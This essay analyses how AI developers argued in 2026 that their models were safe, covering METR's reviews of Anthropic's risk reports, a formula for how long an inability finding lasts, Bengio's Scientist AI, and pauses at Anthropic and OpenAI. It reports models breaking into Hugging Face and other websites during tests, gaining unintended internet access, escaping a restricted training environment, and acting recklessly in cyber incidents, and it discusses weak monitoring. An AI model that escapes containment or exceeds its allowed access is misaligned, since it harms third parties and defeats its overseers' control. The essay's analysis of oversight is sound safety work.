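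The incidents also support the reviewers' objection to DeepMind's case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it had disclosed. It judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Correctly finding that the models were bad at hiding things wouldn't have prevented these attacks.

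### METR's reviews

METR assessed the misalignment argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

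METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's rating but doubted much of the reasoning behind it. If limited capabilities are the main reason for low risk, the rating will become harder to defend with each stronger model. Anthropic would need better safeguards, or better evidence about its models' goals, to keep the risk low at the same level of access.

Some of METR's earlier confidence came from evidence gathered only after Anthropic released a model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such experience can help in deciding whether to keep a model in use, but it can't justify the original decision to release it.

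Anthropic made another inability argument, this time about automated research and development. AI that could do such work without people might improve itself, or develop dangerous technology, faster than anyone could control. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

Models had already scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the tests to show the limits of their abilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the claim of inability therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before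 it could do all of it.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A developer can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument, but it shouldn't rely on doing so again with the next model.

For August, Anthropic used an earlier warning sign. According to SiliconANGLE, the company thought self-improvement might start to be a problem once AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic judged that this had not happened, though with less confidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already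 crossed the early warning threshold.

Both statements can be true if Anthropic set the threshold well below the point of real danger, as an early warning requires. But outsiders can't easily check whether METR or Anthropic was right about the threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

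### How long a finding lasts

If a model's weights, tools and memory stay the same, a finding about what it can't do should stay true over time, although people may find better ways to use the model. The finding becomes unreliable when the developer changes the weights, tools or memory, or applies the finding to newer models.

Developers apply findings from one model to newer ones. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level. Anthropic also applied the conclusion of its 2025 pilot report to future models within specified limits.

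Suppose a certain harm requires an agent with a time horizon four times as long as that of today's best model. The horizon has to double twice to get there. If it doubles every four months, the developer has eight months. If it doubles every seven months, the developer has fourteen. In general, if *d* is the doubling time and *m* is how many times longer the dangerous horizon is than today's, then

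time until danger = *d* × log₂ *m*.

The developer can't use all of this time, because it won't learn how far the models have advanced until it tests again. Subtracting the time between tests gives the time left to act after the next test:

| Doubling time | Time until danger | Left after a test in three months | Left after a test in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
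| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 8 months |

The seven-month doubling time is close to the long-run average for METR's time horizons. The recent estimate of tenfold growth a year implies doubling about every 3.6 months, so the four-month row may be slightly optimistic.

Developers can also turn the calculation around to find out how large a safety margin they need. If *g* is the time between tests and *r* is the time they need to respond, the margin must be at least

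*m* = 2^((*g* + *r*)/*d*).

With six months between tests, two months to respond and a doubling time of four months, the dangerous level must be at least four times today's level, so the fourfold margin in the example is just enough. If the developer tests every three months, it needs a margin of only about 2.4 times. But if a new model might be twice as capable as the trend predicts, the developer should double either margin.

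Reporting and outside review also use up some of the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's August report covered models only up to a month before publication, which he considered a long gap at the current pace. METR's public review of the section on automated research appeared nearly four months after the cut-off date. With a doubling time of four months, that delay is almost half of the eight months in the example.

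Uncertainty about the starting point is an even bigger problem. If danger began at a horizon of 48 hours, a developer relying on METR's central estimate of 12 hours for early 2026 would think it had two doublings left. But METR's range went up to 61 hours, so the true horizon might already have passed 48 hours.

Setting an expiry date also requires an upper limit on what the model can do now, which METR could not find for Mythos 5. A developer with only a lower limit can't tell how close the model is to being dangerous.

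The time horizon is also only a stand-in for abilities such as stealth. Nobody has shown that a particular horizon makes severe harm possible, or that concealment improves at the same rate as software engineering. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. The formula can't solve this problem, but a developer that uses it has to state the growth rate it assumes, so others can dispute it.

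### What a dated finding can justify

Tests showing that an AI lacks an ability can justify deploying it now if the developer limits the claim, keeps a safety margin, tests again before the results go out of date and commits to stopping if they get worse. For the bank, the claim could be that a particular agent, with particular tools and no memory between sessions, failed to divert money past the auditors in 3,000 attempts. The finding would lapse after three months, or sooner if anybody changed the tools or added memory. If the agent succeeded in a later test, the bank would go back to paying suppliers by hand.

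Airlines treat metal fatigue in much the same way. Because any aircraft can crack, they inspect each one often enough to find a crack before it grows to a dangerous size, and they stop flying the aircraft if they find one. This works partly because engineers have measured how fast cracks grow. AI developers have less reliable measurements of how fast abilities grow, and they are trying to make those abilities grow, so they need wider margins and more frequent tests.

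The rule for stopping has to be firm, because a developer will be under the most pressure to ignore it when a new model is most capable. One criticism of Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the latest version of its safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may need flexibility when its tests turn out to be poor, but the inability argument depends on the company stopping once the model gains the ability. The argument provides much less protection if the company can decide whether to continue after seeing a bad result.

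Even with a firm rule, finding that a model lacks an ability can't show that it has good aims. The finding doesn't cover harms that need other abilities, such as the cyberattacks in which Anthropic's models concealed nothing. It also can't justify giving the model more access, since the bank's auditors might catch a false payment but miss a change to the software that records payments.

A finding that lasts three months also can't justify a decision that nobody can reverse. The bank can switch off its agent when the finding lapses, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded. Any of those people can add the memory, tools or training that the model lacked when the developer tested it.

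## Whether developers can choose to leave a capability out

Mowshowitz's forecast implied that memory and planning would arrive whether or not anyone had made them safe. Both arrived, but that doesn't show that developers had no choice. A developer that knows how to build a capability can decline to build it, build it later, or build it and keep it from customers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some work and withheld some models, which provides evidence about how much such choices achieve.

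### Not building, delaying and not releasing

Suppose a company could train a model to break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

If a company never trains a capability into its model, nobody can steal or misuse that capability. But some capabilities may be hard to leave out. For example, a model that gets better at finding bugs in its owner's code also gets better at finding them in other people's. Outsiders may also be able to add what the company left out, though adding memory in the form of stored notes is easier than adding planning that requires expensive training.

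If the company waits a year, it can use that time to improve its security and warn the owners of the networks. The delay helps little if nobody uses the time, or if a competitor trains a similar model in the meantime.

If a company trains a model but doesn't release it, criminals can't buy access, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. But thieves could still copy the weights, the model could still cause an accident during a test, and the company's staff could use it to build a stronger model.

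### Bengio's Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most ambitious proposal for leaving a capability out. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and his co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build AI that understands the world very well but has no goals of its own in it. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea.

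The system has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty as probabilities.

Suppose infections are rising on a hospital ward. The first part might give a 60% probability to dirty air filters and 40% to poor handwashing. The hospital asks whether new filters would bring infections down. If the filters are the cause, the chance is 90%, and if handwashing is the cause, it is 10%. The second part weights each answer by the probability of its theory:

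0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The system answers "58%" and does nothing else. An agent told to reduce infections might order the filters itself. It might also discover that recorded infections fall if nurses test fewer patients.

Bengio and his co-authors also want to change what the system learns from text. A language model given the ward's emails may repeat the manager's claim that everybody washes their hands. Scientist AI would treat the manager's email as evidence that he or she made the claim, and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

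The Scientist AI design leaves out lasting goals, built-in awareness of the system's own situation, and the ability to do anything except answer. It keeps knowledge of planning, because predicting what people will do requires a model of how they plan. An obvious objection is that a programmer could use this knowledge by writing a loop that queries Scientist AI for the action most likely to reduce infections, carries out the answer, reports the result and queries again. The loop and the model together would be an agent. Customers would have good reason to build one because, as Gwern argued, a system that acts is often worth more than one that only advises.

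Bengio accepts that people could turn such a system into an agent. Part of his response is that Scientist AI can estimate the probability that an answer, or an action proposed by another AI, would cause serious harm, and a separate rule can block anything above a set limit. The limit has to be very low if the system checks many actions. If each of 1,000 independent actions has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

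The other part of his answer is political. A technical design can't stop someone who has a copy of the system from removing the check, so preventing that requires security, laws and agreements between countries. I think he is right, but this is a large concession, because Scientist AI might solve the problem of a model with hidden aims of its own without solving the problem of people who want an agent and don't care how safe it is.

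LawZero also has far less money than the companies building agents. It started with about $30 million in donations, while OpenAI was planning for $1.4 trillion worth of computing. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is so large that Scientist AI, if it works, will probably first be used to check other companies' agents rather than replace them.

### Technologies that people have held back

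Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people slow valuable technologies often enough that it shouldn't seem strange. She listed examples from medicine, genetics, energy and weapons.

One is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some of these experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

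Another example is vaccines against strep A bacteria. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that restraint is possible and that it can be a mistake.

Her example of human genetic modification is the closest to a competitive race. Countries could expect some advantage from healthier or more capable citizens, yet few have pursued genetic modification, even though no treaty among all of them forbids it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

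These cases differ from AI in several ways that affect how easy it is to hold a technology back:

| Technology | Money at stake at the time | How easily someone could work in secret | Who could build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Little, since the industry barely existed | Fairly easily, but scientists wanted to publish | A modest number of specialist laboratories |
| Strep A vaccines | Moderate | Hardly at all, since a vaccine needs approval before sale | Drug companies and research groups |
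| Inherited changes to human genes | Possibly large, but decades away | For a while, as He did | Many laboratories and fertility clinics |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Enormous and immediate | Easily for software, less easily for large data centres | A handful of companies, with others months behind |

Restraint is much harder for AI than in any of these cases because more money is at stake. Nobody at Asilomar had to give up billions of dollars in yearly sales. AI is easier in one respect, because so few companies can afford the largest training runs, and those runs need chips and electricity that a government can count. Genetic editing needs much less equipment, yet most laboratories still don't edit human embryos that will become children.

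Grace's examples therefore refute the claim that people always build what they profitably can, but they don't show that AI companies will hold back. In all three, the restraint came from a profession, a regulator or a widely shared rule. None depended on one company stopping while its competitors carried on.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he described what Anthropic had done about it.

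Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

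Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect with a computer model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

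Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks. The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks looking for better training methods, and the model they start in January can use whatever they find.

Six weeks of security work could still matter far more than a few days of progress if it kept thieves from copying the weights. Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons for the delay, so it would be unfair to judge the decision only by how long it holds back AI in general.

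Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

### OpenAI's pauses

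OpenAI slowed model training to strengthen its security after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The break-in happened during an internal test of the models' hacking skills, and OpenAI's officials did not know about it at the time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Then OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI uses this label for a model that, given only a general goal, can devise new attacks on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish. So the ability that worried the company was partly a form of planning.

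The incident happened in July, but OpenAI announced its main limits on training on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

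OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reached the critical level. OpenAI applied this rule to Astra even though it had not established that the model had reached that level. When a developer can no longer support an inability argument by showing that a model lacks an ability, it should act as if the model has it, as OpenAI did here.

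After the pause, another internal model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training again, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI had changed how and when it developed Astra, but it still released the model, and customers were using it by November.

### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is harder to interpret. The model scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's general capabilities index, a gap Mowshowitz estimated at about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

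Mowshowitz suggested several reasons for keeping Model 2 inside the company. It might be too specialised to interest customers or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to help its competitors catch up. Only some of these would count as restraint, and a company that keeps a model for its own use has not given up the model's capabilities.

Withholding Model 2 may also do little to slow the arrival of new capabilities, since Anthropic can still use it to build the next model.

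A model kept inside a company can still act outside it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one of its evaluations and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

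Anthropic has started an experiment that deals more directly with models like Model 2. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

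| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits have a larger effect than the six-week training delay because they apply to every new generation of models. Six generations with a 14-day wait each would make 84 days of waiting, but Gould and Bostock estimate a total effect of 37 days. The effect is smaller because researchers can still use the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

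These figures all come from versions of the same computer model, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company that could decide for itself which models "advance the frontier" might wait much less often.

Critics found the 14 days far too short. In an earlier post, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h. Lifland was kinder, calling the wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer ones.

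### What one company can achieve alone

A company that refuses to build a capability has little effect on whether the world gets it. In the earlier example of five developers with no shared barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 97% to 94% if one drops out.

If the leading developer pauses work on an ability and nothing else changes, the ability is delayed by the length of the pause or of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter, because the next developer gets there once the lead runs out. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, one American company can delay the ability by a few months at most, and all of them together can delay it by up to a year.

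The calculation may be too pessimistic. Developers copy one another's methods and train on one another's outputs, so if the leader stops publishing its methods and releasing models, its competitors may slow down too. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because a company that stops loses revenue, and its researchers might leave for a competitor.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why Anthropic might keep going. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% of the time if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops, the chance of things going well is 60%. If it continues and is as likely as not to come first, that chance is 70%.

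This assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If it makes everyone hurry, and hurrying lowers the chance by ten percentage points whoever wins, the chance is 70% if Anthropic is first and 50% if somebody else is. The average is 60%, so Anthropic gains nothing by continuing. Grace made the related point that the winner of what people call an arms race may also lose. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the commenter's argument depends on a company's own estimate of how much safer it is than its competitors, and companies are not good judges of that.

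One company acting alone can still secure its weights, keep its most dangerous models away from customers and show that a waiting period is practical. Amodei calls the hope that competitors will copy such practices a "Race to the Top". He says companies often become more interested in a safety practice when people who turned down their job offers tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate and its race to build superintelligence spurs on its competitors.

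### Agreements and laws

A rule that binds every developer would keep competitors from overtaking whoever stops. Many people at the companies want one. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI also acknowledges it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

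The proposals differ mainly in how long a slowdown they aim for. Amodei wants an American law that requires risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and the waiting period. The law would also let the government block dangerous models, even those intended only for a company's internal use. He thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland supports much of this but would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects safety to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. If China refused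 a deal, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

An international deal would depend on each country being able to check that the others were complying. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but would find it much harder to see what researchers were doing with the chips inside. The rules would also have to cover models that companies never release, since those may do most of the research. Such a deal would do little to keep out memory or simple planning loops, because programmers can already add these to models that anyone can download.
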